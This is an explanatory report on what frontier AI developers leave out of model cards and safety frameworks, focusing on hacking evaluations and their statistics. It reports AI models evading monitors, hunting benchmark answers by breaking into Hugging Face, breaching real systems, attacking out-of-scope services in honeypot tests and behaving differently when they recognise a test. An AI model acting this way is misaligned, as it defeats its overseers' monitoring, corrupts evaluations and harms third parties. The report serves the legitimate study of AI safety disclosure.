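# Missing safety and hacking results in frontier AI model releases

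## What do developers publish when they release a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases one, it usually tests the model for abilities that could do serious harm, including breaking into computer systems and helping someone make a biological weapon. It then publishes some of the results. Others stay inside the company or come out later, and some tests are never run. A disclosure gap exists when the public record at release lacks safety-relevant information that the developer has or could be expected to have.

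To spot missing results, a reader needs some idea of what a developer should publish, which depends on two kinds of document. A model card or system card describes one model and normally comes out with it. A safety framework is a standing policy that the company writes in advance and applies to each model.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a document in which developers describe a model's tests, limits and safeguards. The format dates from the late 2010s and includes sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) points out that the readers are often other developers who want to build the model into their own product and have to check it against laws and standards. The paper lists 43 things that ethics guidelines and documentation schemes ask for, and checks ten published cards for them. All ten covered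 the quality of the training or testing. None explained what the developer had done to secure the model against outside threats, although earlier studies had singled out half of the cards for praise. The results show that the format leaves much to the developer's discretion, but they are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because the sample is small and most of the cards came from outside the big frontier companies.

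A system card also covers the product around the model, including the filters on inputs and outputs, the monitoring, and the tools the model can use. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine that needs a car around it. The paper divides a system card into four parts (intended use, details of the model and its data, test results, and known weaknesses), and its intended reader works at a firm that is deciding whether to adopt the system. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their frontier models. Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft issues similar documents called "Transparency Notes". There is no standard structure, and the names are used inconsistently. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi reviews a document that he calls a system card in the headline and "only an OpenAI model card" in the text.

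He also calls it "a light read" because it lacks much of what he usually finds in Anthropic's cards. Readers like him are a second audience for these documents. They read each card the day it appears and compare it with the previous one and with competitors' cards. They can compare companies only where both published the same kind of result.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, hacking, everyday harmful requests, and behaviour when the model works as an agent on a computer. On hacking, Anthropic reports that the model matches or beats two of its predecessors on all the tests in the card, and that it sees no sign of an ability to develop novel attacks. System cards also include unfavourable findings. OpenAI admits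 in its *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point digest issued alongside the full system card for GPT-6 Astra, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instruct it to.

External evaluators, which are organizations other than the developer, do some of the testing reported in a card. They may be government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profits like METR, or commercial security firms. The developer chooses how much of their work goes into the card. In the Opus 5.5 summary's passage on AI research, Anthropic gives external testing one sentence, reporting that the findings agreed with its own conclusion. Evaluators can also publish their own findings if their arrangement with the developer allows it.

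### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of capability. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists the usual parts: risks, thresholds for each, tests of whether a model has reached them, safeguards to apply if it has, and rules on who decides. Every member firm has published a framework that names advanced hacking as a key risk. Regulators also read these documents, and OpenAI wrote a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law, which it keeps separate from its older policy.

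A framework typically sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers added safeguards or limits on release. Companies could instead set the threshold by the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or by an estimated level of risk, which is what people care about but is very hard to calculate. For hacking, the Frontier Model Forum finds that most companies have settled on capability, using variations of two thresholds. One is a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. The wording still differs enough that two companies can both report a model below the threshold and mean different things. Amazon's threshold concerns help to a "moderately skilled actor", while Meta's concerns automated compromise of a well-protected corporate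 network. Several companies ask whether the help is "significant" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgment about what that means.

OpenAI's two levels for cybersecurity are the ones that matter most in the events of 2026. They come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only "severe harm", defined as either death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

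A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It can do that by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities.

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems in real use, with no human help. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second condition is that the model can devise new kinds of attack on well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, when a person has given it only a broad goal.

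Roughly, a High model makes existing kinds of attack easier and more frequent, while a Critical model makes unprecedented kinds possible. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls, protection against misuse before outsiders get access, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

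To decide a model's level, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a warning sign. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as expert attempts at real attacks. It makes a "holistic judgment", so no particular test score automatically makes a model High or Critical. The company's leadership has the final say on the safeguards the group recommends. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations and its reasons for going ahead. It also reserves the right to redact or summarize results, for example to protect intellectual property or safety, so the full record exists only inside the company.

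A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticized the High level as vague and the Critical level as extremely high, because a model might give human hackers frightening help well before it automated their work. The complaint about vagueness still looks right, but OpenAI's models have since reached Critical. The first model it treated as High came out in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, then unreleased, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said Astra had met the threshold. The evidence included a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it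 on 20 more recent ones. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also built a chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began the release two days later. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers, as Critical, up from High for the model's predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

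A developer may apply one of these labels because a model has demonstrated an ability, or only because the developer cannot rule that ability out. OpenAI states that it has at times treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, out of caution. The wording of the labels may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way, though OpenAI still applied the 2025 conditions when it rated Astra in September.

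### The forms a disclosure gap can take

Missing results take eight main forms. Two of the examples below are invented, because real cases are by nature hard to see.

1. The developer ran no test. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better answer to many risks of harmful manipulation than testing the model beforehand, so a reader may find no pre-release result for them.
2. The developer ran a test and did not report it. Imagine a company that sets a model forty hacking exercises and prints the scores for twenty-five.
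3. The report came after the release. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September 2026, and its results on the hardest simulated network at the UK's AI Security Institute appeared on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).
4. The developer gave a verdict without numbers. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it cited strong performance in preliminary evaluations and gave no scores.
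5. The tested version, or its safeguards, differed from the release. An earlier checkpoint (a saved version from training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the checkpoint that partners received did so in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.
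6. The developer left out an external evaluator's findings. Imagine that a security firm defeats a model's safeguards in two days, and the card records only that outside testing took place.
7. The developer did not report an incident. Anthropic announced that its models had breached real systems during evaluations only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar breach of its own, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* recounts.
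8. The developer used a model only inside the company and never documented it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI treats practical use by its own employees as a separate stage before public release, and a model that stops there has no launch for a system card to accompany.

These descriptions are not accusations. Anthropic may not have known about its breaches any earlier, and the AI Security Institute may have tested Astra only after the launch. Differences between test and release conditions also don't always leave a gap, because readers can allow for them once they are stated. The Institute switched off the cyber safeguards on the models it tested, which is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, and it tells readers that the results do not reflect public use. OpenAI likewise notes that its published Astra results reflect a special access programme for security work,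 not the default product.

Readers will find it hardest to tell a test that was never run from one that was run but not reported. If a model's card has no result for a well-known hacking test, the developer may have skipped the test, run it and got an unremarkable result, or run it and got an alarming one. The developer's internal records would settle the question. OpenAI lets its employees request a summary of the test results that went to the Safety Advisory Group, subject to limits for sensitive material, but does not offer the summary to the public.

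OpenAI's framework promises tests for only some models, so outsiders can't presume that every model was tested. The framework applies to deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Smaller models derived from one already judged below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures. If the material for a minor update doesn't mention hacking, that could be an omission, or it could be consistent with the framework.

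The format of these documents also reveals little about whether results are missing. Each company chooses its own headings, so an omitted result leaves no empty field for readers to notice. Accurate wording can leave the same doubt. For example, Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with earlier models on "all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". The statement is true whether or not Anthropic ran other evaluations, and it is not evidence that it did. A complete list of the tests run, with a note beside each withheld score, would remove the doubt without revealing the withheld scores.

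## What must a report on hacking ability contain before an outsider can judge it?

Outsiders can't judge a hacking score unless they know what kind of test produced it and under what conditions the developer ran it. In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser. According to hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's card, in *Firefox 147*, the model succeeded 85.2% of the time if partial success counts, and 4.4% of the time if it had to take full control of what code the browser ran, with the two easiest flaws excluded. Anthropic could have truthfully published either number alone.

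### From puzzles to simulated networks

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag task. A tester hides a string of characters in a small, purpose-built system, gives the model access, and counts the task as solved if the model returns the string. Software can check the answer, so testers can easily run many of these tasks. The drawback is that someone designed each puzzle to have a solution, and most puzzles test one skill at a time.

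Capture-the-flag challenges are also becoming too easy to show differences between strong models. OpenAI's results on them rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. *Section 3*, by hugobowne, reports that Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 both got perfect scores on Cybench, a public set of these challenges, and that Anthropic no longer considers it informative about frontier models. Researchers call such a test saturated. It can still identify a weak model, but it can't separate two strong ones. Despite their tie on Cybench, Opus 4.6 scored 7.6% on the Firefox test and Mythos Preview scored 85.2%, again excluding the two easiest flaws and counting partial success.

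Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the gap was hard to see because many of the tests first used to compare them were close to saturated. The gap became visible once researchers released harder tests.

A developer has good reason to drop a saturated test. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, lists four hacking tests, and Cybench is not among them. The list for Claude Opus 5, from July, also omits CyberGym and includes two new tests. Replacing tests keeps the results informative, but it breaks the series of scores that readers need to track progress from model to model. Developers could fix most of this by explaining in a sentence why they dropped each test, as Anthropic did for Cybench, and by reporting a last score on it.

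The harder tests mostly use real software. They cover different stages of the work:

- CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which the model must reproduce a known flaw in open-source software. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, with one attempt per task.
- ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.
- Anthropic's test based on OSS-Fuzz measures whether a model can find flaws and then exploit them with little human steering.

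A model can be good at one stage of hacking and poor at the next. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 finds flaws at nearly the rate of Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, but is considerably worse at exploiting them. A single combined score would have hidden this difference, which matters a lot because defenders also want models to find flaws.

None of these tests shows whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. For that, testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which the model attempts a multi-step attack. The Last Ones, one of the AI Security Institute's ranges, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company network. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. OpenAI describes a range test the Institute set up in July 2026. The model's instructions were to act as a security expert, get through three connected environments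 and retrieve a final flag. They also specified which networks were in scope and which systems were not.

Ranges are the most realistic of these tests, but they are easier than real networks in some respects. The Institute notes that its ranges do not yet include all real-world defensive conditions, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A completed run is good evidence that the model can plan and chain many steps, but much weaker evidence that it would get past an alert security team.

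### What a usable report states

For any of these tests, an outsider needs nine pieces of information.

1. The checkpoint. Some people thought Mythos Preview's hacking ability was overhyped, and Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to their having discussed an earlier version of the model.
2. Whether the safeguards were on. Shivam, in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports an internal OpenAI test made up of requests for advanced offensive work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95%. The 1.5% is mostly a measure of refusal, and anyone who read it as a measure of skill would be badly wrong.
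3. The tools. A model that can run programs and inspect the results will do better than one that can only write text. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state which tools, skills and resources they assume an attacker has, and the test should match those assumptions.
4. The token budget. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a bigger budget lets it work for longer. On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute found that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, as monkfrom.earth's *GPT-5.5 AISI cyber evaluation* relays. A score at a smaller budget is a lower bound on what the model can do.
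5. The number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time, if the tries are independent. "Solved" could refer to either figure.
6. The success rule. This is what separates 85.2% from 4.4% in the Firefox example.
7. A human baseline, such as how long a skilled professional needs for the same task. Without one, a reader can rank the models but can't tell whether the best of them works at the level of a student or an expert.
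8. Contamination checks. A model may be remembering answers from its training data, which is why OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the extra test on recent flaws.
9. Cheating checks. A model may get the answer by a route that the test's designers did not intend. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they were looking for the solutions to ExploitGym. Had they succeeded unnoticed, their ExploitGym score would have been meaningless, though the break-in would have been stronger evidence of hacking ability than any score.

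Items 2 to 5 describe the elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability. Weak elicitation produces low scores, and a low score is usually convenient for a company that wants to release a model. A reader should be most suspicious of a reassuring result that comes without these four items.

Some reports have given none of the nine items. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of companies' published tests, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that the model card for Llama 4 listed the kinds of hacking ability Meta had evaluated but gave no quantitative results.

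### Ten attempts on a 32-step network

The number of attempts matters because cyber ranges are expensive to run and testers often make only ten. On a network called The Last Ones, Mythos Preview went from 3 completed runs in 10 to 6 in 10 between checkpoints. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that the model's ability doubled.

If each attempt is independent and the model has a fixed true chance of success, p, the observed 3 out of 10 is compatible with many values of p. The exact 95% interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the lowest and highest plausible values. At the bottom of the interval, a model would get 3 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and at the top it would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on the same cyber range. The table also includes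 a hypothetical model that never finishes.

| Model | Completed runs | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Imaginary model | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

The two Mythos Preview intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether two rates differ, but a direct comparison using Fisher's exact test also gives little evidence of a difference. If both checkpoints had equal ability, a gap of three or more runs would occur about 37% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, the Institute would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

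The later checkpoint may still have been better. The Decoder reported that it was the first model to complete all of the Institute's attack simulations, including one that no earlier model had completed, which is separate evidence of improvement. The Institute also plots the average number of steps a model completes against the tokens it uses. That average includes the failed runs, so it is higher for a model that stalls at step 31 than for one that stalls at step 5. But a reader who has only "3 of 10" and "6 of 10" can't conclude much from the difference.

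The last row of the table, for zero successes, matters most for disclosure. A model with a success rate of p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.31. So a developer could truthfully report that its model never completed the range in ten attempts, and the model might still succeed nearly a third of the time. To bring the top of the interval below 5%, the developer would need 72 failures in a row.

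A single completed run proves that the model can do the task, at least in that setting, but no number of failed runs proves that it can't. Ten failures are far too few to show that success is rare. The statement "The model did not complete the range" should always come with the number of attempts and the budget, because any confidence interval for the success rate applies only to the conditions of the test.

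### How much of this do published results usually include?

A report needs to contain very little before an outsider can judge it, at least for AI tests in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for test results and uses it to audit what is already public. The record's contents are based on 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The authors' software fills in the records from existing databases, so developers don't have to complete another form.

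Each record has a path that specifies exactly what a score measures, from the family of tests down to the individual test, the subset of tasks and the scoring rule. The two Firefox figures would get separate entries because they use different scoring rules. The system also flags missing settings, sparse documentation, results that only one party has reported, and scores that readers can't fairly compare.

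The audit covers 5,816 models, 635 tests and more than 100,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, the developers' reports included 0.0% of these settings and the outside reports included 16.6%. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs, so readers usually have no other score to compare. Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold 51.9% of the time.

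That last figure is the best argument for the whole checklist. If test conditions made little difference, independent scores would mostly agree.

The audit has limits as evidence about hacking results. It covers every kind of AI test, and its basic settings, such as the prompt template and the maximum answer length, matter less for a cyber range than the tools or the safeguards. Some details may be marked blank because they were in a long PDF and never reached the databases. More importantly for disclosure gaps, the system cannot flag a test whose score nobody published, though it can flag a published score that lacks a token budget.

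### Three releases against the checklist

Three releases from 2026 make a useful comparison: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber in November. Anthropic summarizes its hacking tests in the system card. Google's model card has a long companion report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Cyber appear in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*.

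| Item | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The released model blocks exploit generation and penetration testing | The threshold verdict concerns the model without mitigations; Google tests the safeguards separately | OpenAI gives the rate of staying in scope with and without safety instructions |
| Tools, budget, attempts | Little human steering on the OSS-Fuzz test | The cyber chapter has its own part on elicitation | Press accounts give percentages alone |
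| Success rule | Separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws | A verdict on whether the model may give attackers "significant uplift" | Exploiting a specified flaw; leaving an out-of-scope service alone |
| Point of comparison | Mythos 5 | Earlier Gemini models | GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra |
| Contamination and cheating | Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking | The weapons chapter has a heading on deliberate underperformance; the cyber chapter has none | Training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident |

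The headline results for all three models give a product name but not a checkpoint. They also compare the models only with other AI models, which shows progress but not how any of them would compare with a human professional.

Anthropic's summary is strongest on naming its tests. It lists five (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym), along with range testing by the AI Security Institute. OpenAI also uses ExploitGym, so a reader could in principle compare the two companies' results on it if the budgets and number of attempts match. Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for hacking, which is useful context but does not rule out contamination, because a model can learn the published solution to a task from ordinary web data.

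Google gives the clearest verdict, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Google cannot rule out that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching the company's first capability threshold for hacking. That is a reasonable basis for adding safeguards, but readers can't use it to compare Argon's hacking ability with that of GPT-6 Cyber or Opus 5, because "cannot rule out" and "approaching" could describe a model just short of the threshold or one well past it. Although the report runs to 217 pages, about seven of them on hacking ability, thezvi, who worked through it, complains that he often got scores with no way to tell what they meant.

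He also found that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognize that it is being tested. It's unclear how much this affects the results, but if a model behaves differently when it notices a test, its hacking scores could understate its ability. Google gave this issue a separate heading for chemical and biological weapons, and it would make sense to do the same for hacking.

OpenAI's release has the most numbers. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, which uses widely deployed business software, and found 40.3% of the flaws in a test where it could not see the source code. Because 95% is close to the maximum score, RemoteExploitBench can measure little further improvement in the next model.

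In November, OpenAI published ExploitGym scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The older model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, had scored 39.5% in June, according to CyberMaterial's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Cyber*. That conflicts with OpenAI's statement in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber did better than GPT-5.5 Cyber on the same test. Either one of the press reports has a figure wrong, or OpenAI changed something between June and November, such as the selection of tasks, the budget or the success rule. Help Net Security describes the November version as attacks on a remote target, which may be the change. The two November scores are probably comparable, since OpenAI published them together. Neither can safely be compared with the June score, and a line about test conditions would have warned readers of this.

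The most interesting result comes from OpenAI's honeypot test, which gives the model a job to do near a vulnerable service that it has no permission to attack. GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions and in 100% with them. The figure for GPT-5.6 Cyber was 94.49%. The new model therefore went out of scope in about 1 in 1,400 tests without safety instructions, compared with about 1 in 18 for the old one.

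The press accounts give the rate but not the number of tests or what happened in the failures. If there was only one failure, rounding to 99.93% requires between 1,334 and 1,538 tests. More failures would require more tests, so OpenAI must have run at least 1,334. That is a respectable sample, far better than ten runs on a range. But with only one failure, the rise from 99.93% to 100% could easily be chance, because even if the safety instructions had no effect, a second batch of the same size would have no failures more than a third of the time.

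Readers also can't tell from the rate how bad the failures were. The model might have attacked the forbidden service and reported it at once, or it might have concealed what it did. A 0.07% rate would mean about 70 incidents in 100,000 runs of real work, though the real rate could be lower because a honeypot deliberately gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. A customer would want to know which kind of incident to expect. OpenAI could describe the failures in a short paragraph without revealing any method of attack.

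Contamination from training is also a problem. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the trade outlet CyberScoop, reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulated evaluation that mimicked the Hugging Face incident. Training a model not to repeat a serious mistake is sensible, but the more closely the honeypot resembles that simulation, the less its result shows about situations the model has never practised. OpenAI acknowledged the general point in September, when it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how its honeypot test related to training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

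Astra's results show why the caveat is needed. In OpenAI's launch figures, Astra went beyond the authorized target 0% of the time. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that the system card also described outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. Both results can be correct because they come from different tests, but a reader who saw only the 0% figure would have had no reason to suspect that the other result existed.

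## How did the practice of publishing safety results develop?

Researchers designed the first model cards to show where a model performed badly. By 2026 the most worrying results were successes at dangerous tasks, such as attacking a simulated company network. Hiding a weakness protects a company's sales, but a company that hides a dangerous ability can argue, sometimes correctly, that it is protecting the public. The main promises to publish since 2023 have therefore included an exception for harmful information, and each company usually decides for itself when the exception applies.

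### From model cards to the GPT-4 system card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It was to be a record of one to two pages for every released model, with results broken down by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. Most of the team worked at Google, and they were responding to biased software. One of their examples was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Buyers of such systems got very little information about which people the systems worked for. The paper includes two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects abusive comments.

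Their template had nine sections. Developers were to state which version of the model the card described, how it differed from earlier versions, and how much its scores varied. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal "proprietary training techniques", and they accepted that developers might be unable to provide details of the training data. They hoped companies would publish cards anyway, because a card helps customers choose between models. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), Liang and colleagues analysed a large number of cards in 2024 and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

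In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and preventing others from checking it. But OpenAI had published sample texts and test scores from the full model on the day of the announcement, which shows that a developer can withhold a model without withholding its results.

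OpenAI published a system card of about 60 pages with GPT-4 in March 2023. It had recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for dangers, including hacking. GPT-4 was useful for drafting phishing messages and explaining some software flaws, but poor at finding new flaws. OpenAI presented this as expert judgment, without a score readers could compare with the next model's. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, but OpenAI acknowledged in the card that the Center never had the final version.

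OpenAI also disclosed less about the model itself than it had with GPT-2. It published a long document about GPT-4's risks but included very little about how it had built the model. Citing competition and safety, it withheld GPT-4's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. GPT-4 was going into a commercial product with a huge audience, so OpenAI had good reason both to reassure the public about the dangers and to keep the design from rivals.

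### The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI wrote the GPT-4 card by choice. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the US government that they would publish something similar, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). According to the full text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", each covering "the safety evaluations conducted", significant limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The dangers they agreed to test for included hacking, such as a model's ability to help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use".

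The exception covered evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the results that matter most here. Companies had to publish them only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They made that judgment themselves and did not promise to tell readers when they had left something out. A company could therefore run a hacking test, decide that the score was too sensitive, and leave the test out of its report without breaking its promise.

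The pledge was also narrow in scope. It applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which at the time meant GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and a few others. This could mean the frontier as of July 2023, which would put nearly every later flagship in scope. It could also mean a frontier that moves with the industry, in which case a company would not have to publish a report on a new model that only matched its best competitor. Companies also had to report only when they released a model publicly, so they did not have to report on models they used internally or gave only to partners.

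The pledge was this loose partly because the White House wanted action before legislation was ready. It called the pledge a first step towards binding rules, but nobody could enforce it in the meantime. In VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, Paul Barrett of New York University welcomed the promise of testing before release but urged Congress to pass a law requiring transparency. Although companies had agreed to report what they found, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, pointed out that the pledge contained no principles for deciding whether to release a model.

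The next pledge, meant to fill that gap, came on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced commitments from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025. The policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the following summit, in France. They would define thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how they chose them, and, in the extreme, not develop or release a model they could not make safe enough.

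They also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of all this, except where it "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. The 2023 pledge had exempted only results that would be irresponsible to publish. The Seoul text added commercial information and left each company to weigh the harm against the benefit. However, signatories agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, the details they could not make public. At the time, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the transparency commitment as limited.

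What the companies had to disclose also changed. The 2023 pledge listed the contents of a report on a particular model. The Seoul signatories repeated the general promise to report capabilities and limitations, but most of the new detail concerned process, such as how a company assesses risk and who is responsible. A company can explain its process at length without publishing any scores. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) tried to make the duty to be transparent more concrete. Its list of things to share includes the names of the outside bodies that will test a model, their resources, and how many weeks they will get. Those details would help readers a lot, because an evaluator with one week and little support will usually find less than one with three months.

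The Seoul promise spread the practice of writing safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Reporting on individual models improved less steadily, and some model cards in 2025 came out late or not at all.

### Reports, notices and audits in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, then committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months in addition to its system cards. The report covers all its publicly deployed models, plus any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. It contains test results, an assessment of the danger that remains after safeguards, and the company's reasons for believing that the benefits justify that danger. If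 Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model falls under the policy, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of the model. The public therefore gets some information about the riskiest models even if they are never released.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 also stopped making that commitment unconditionally. Anthropic's reason was that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Williams and Freund give a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

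This is a good argument for separating reports from penalties. A company will find it easier to publish an alarming result if publication doesn't automatically stop its work. But the result then has less effect. Williams and Freund expect that a Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable but still defended deployment would cause much less of a stir than a pause. They disliked the new policy at first and later came round to it, but they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions.

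Anthropic lists four grounds for redaction (legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy) and says there may be others. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether the redactions are that heavy. One useful internal check is that ordinary staff receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version hides too much. In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

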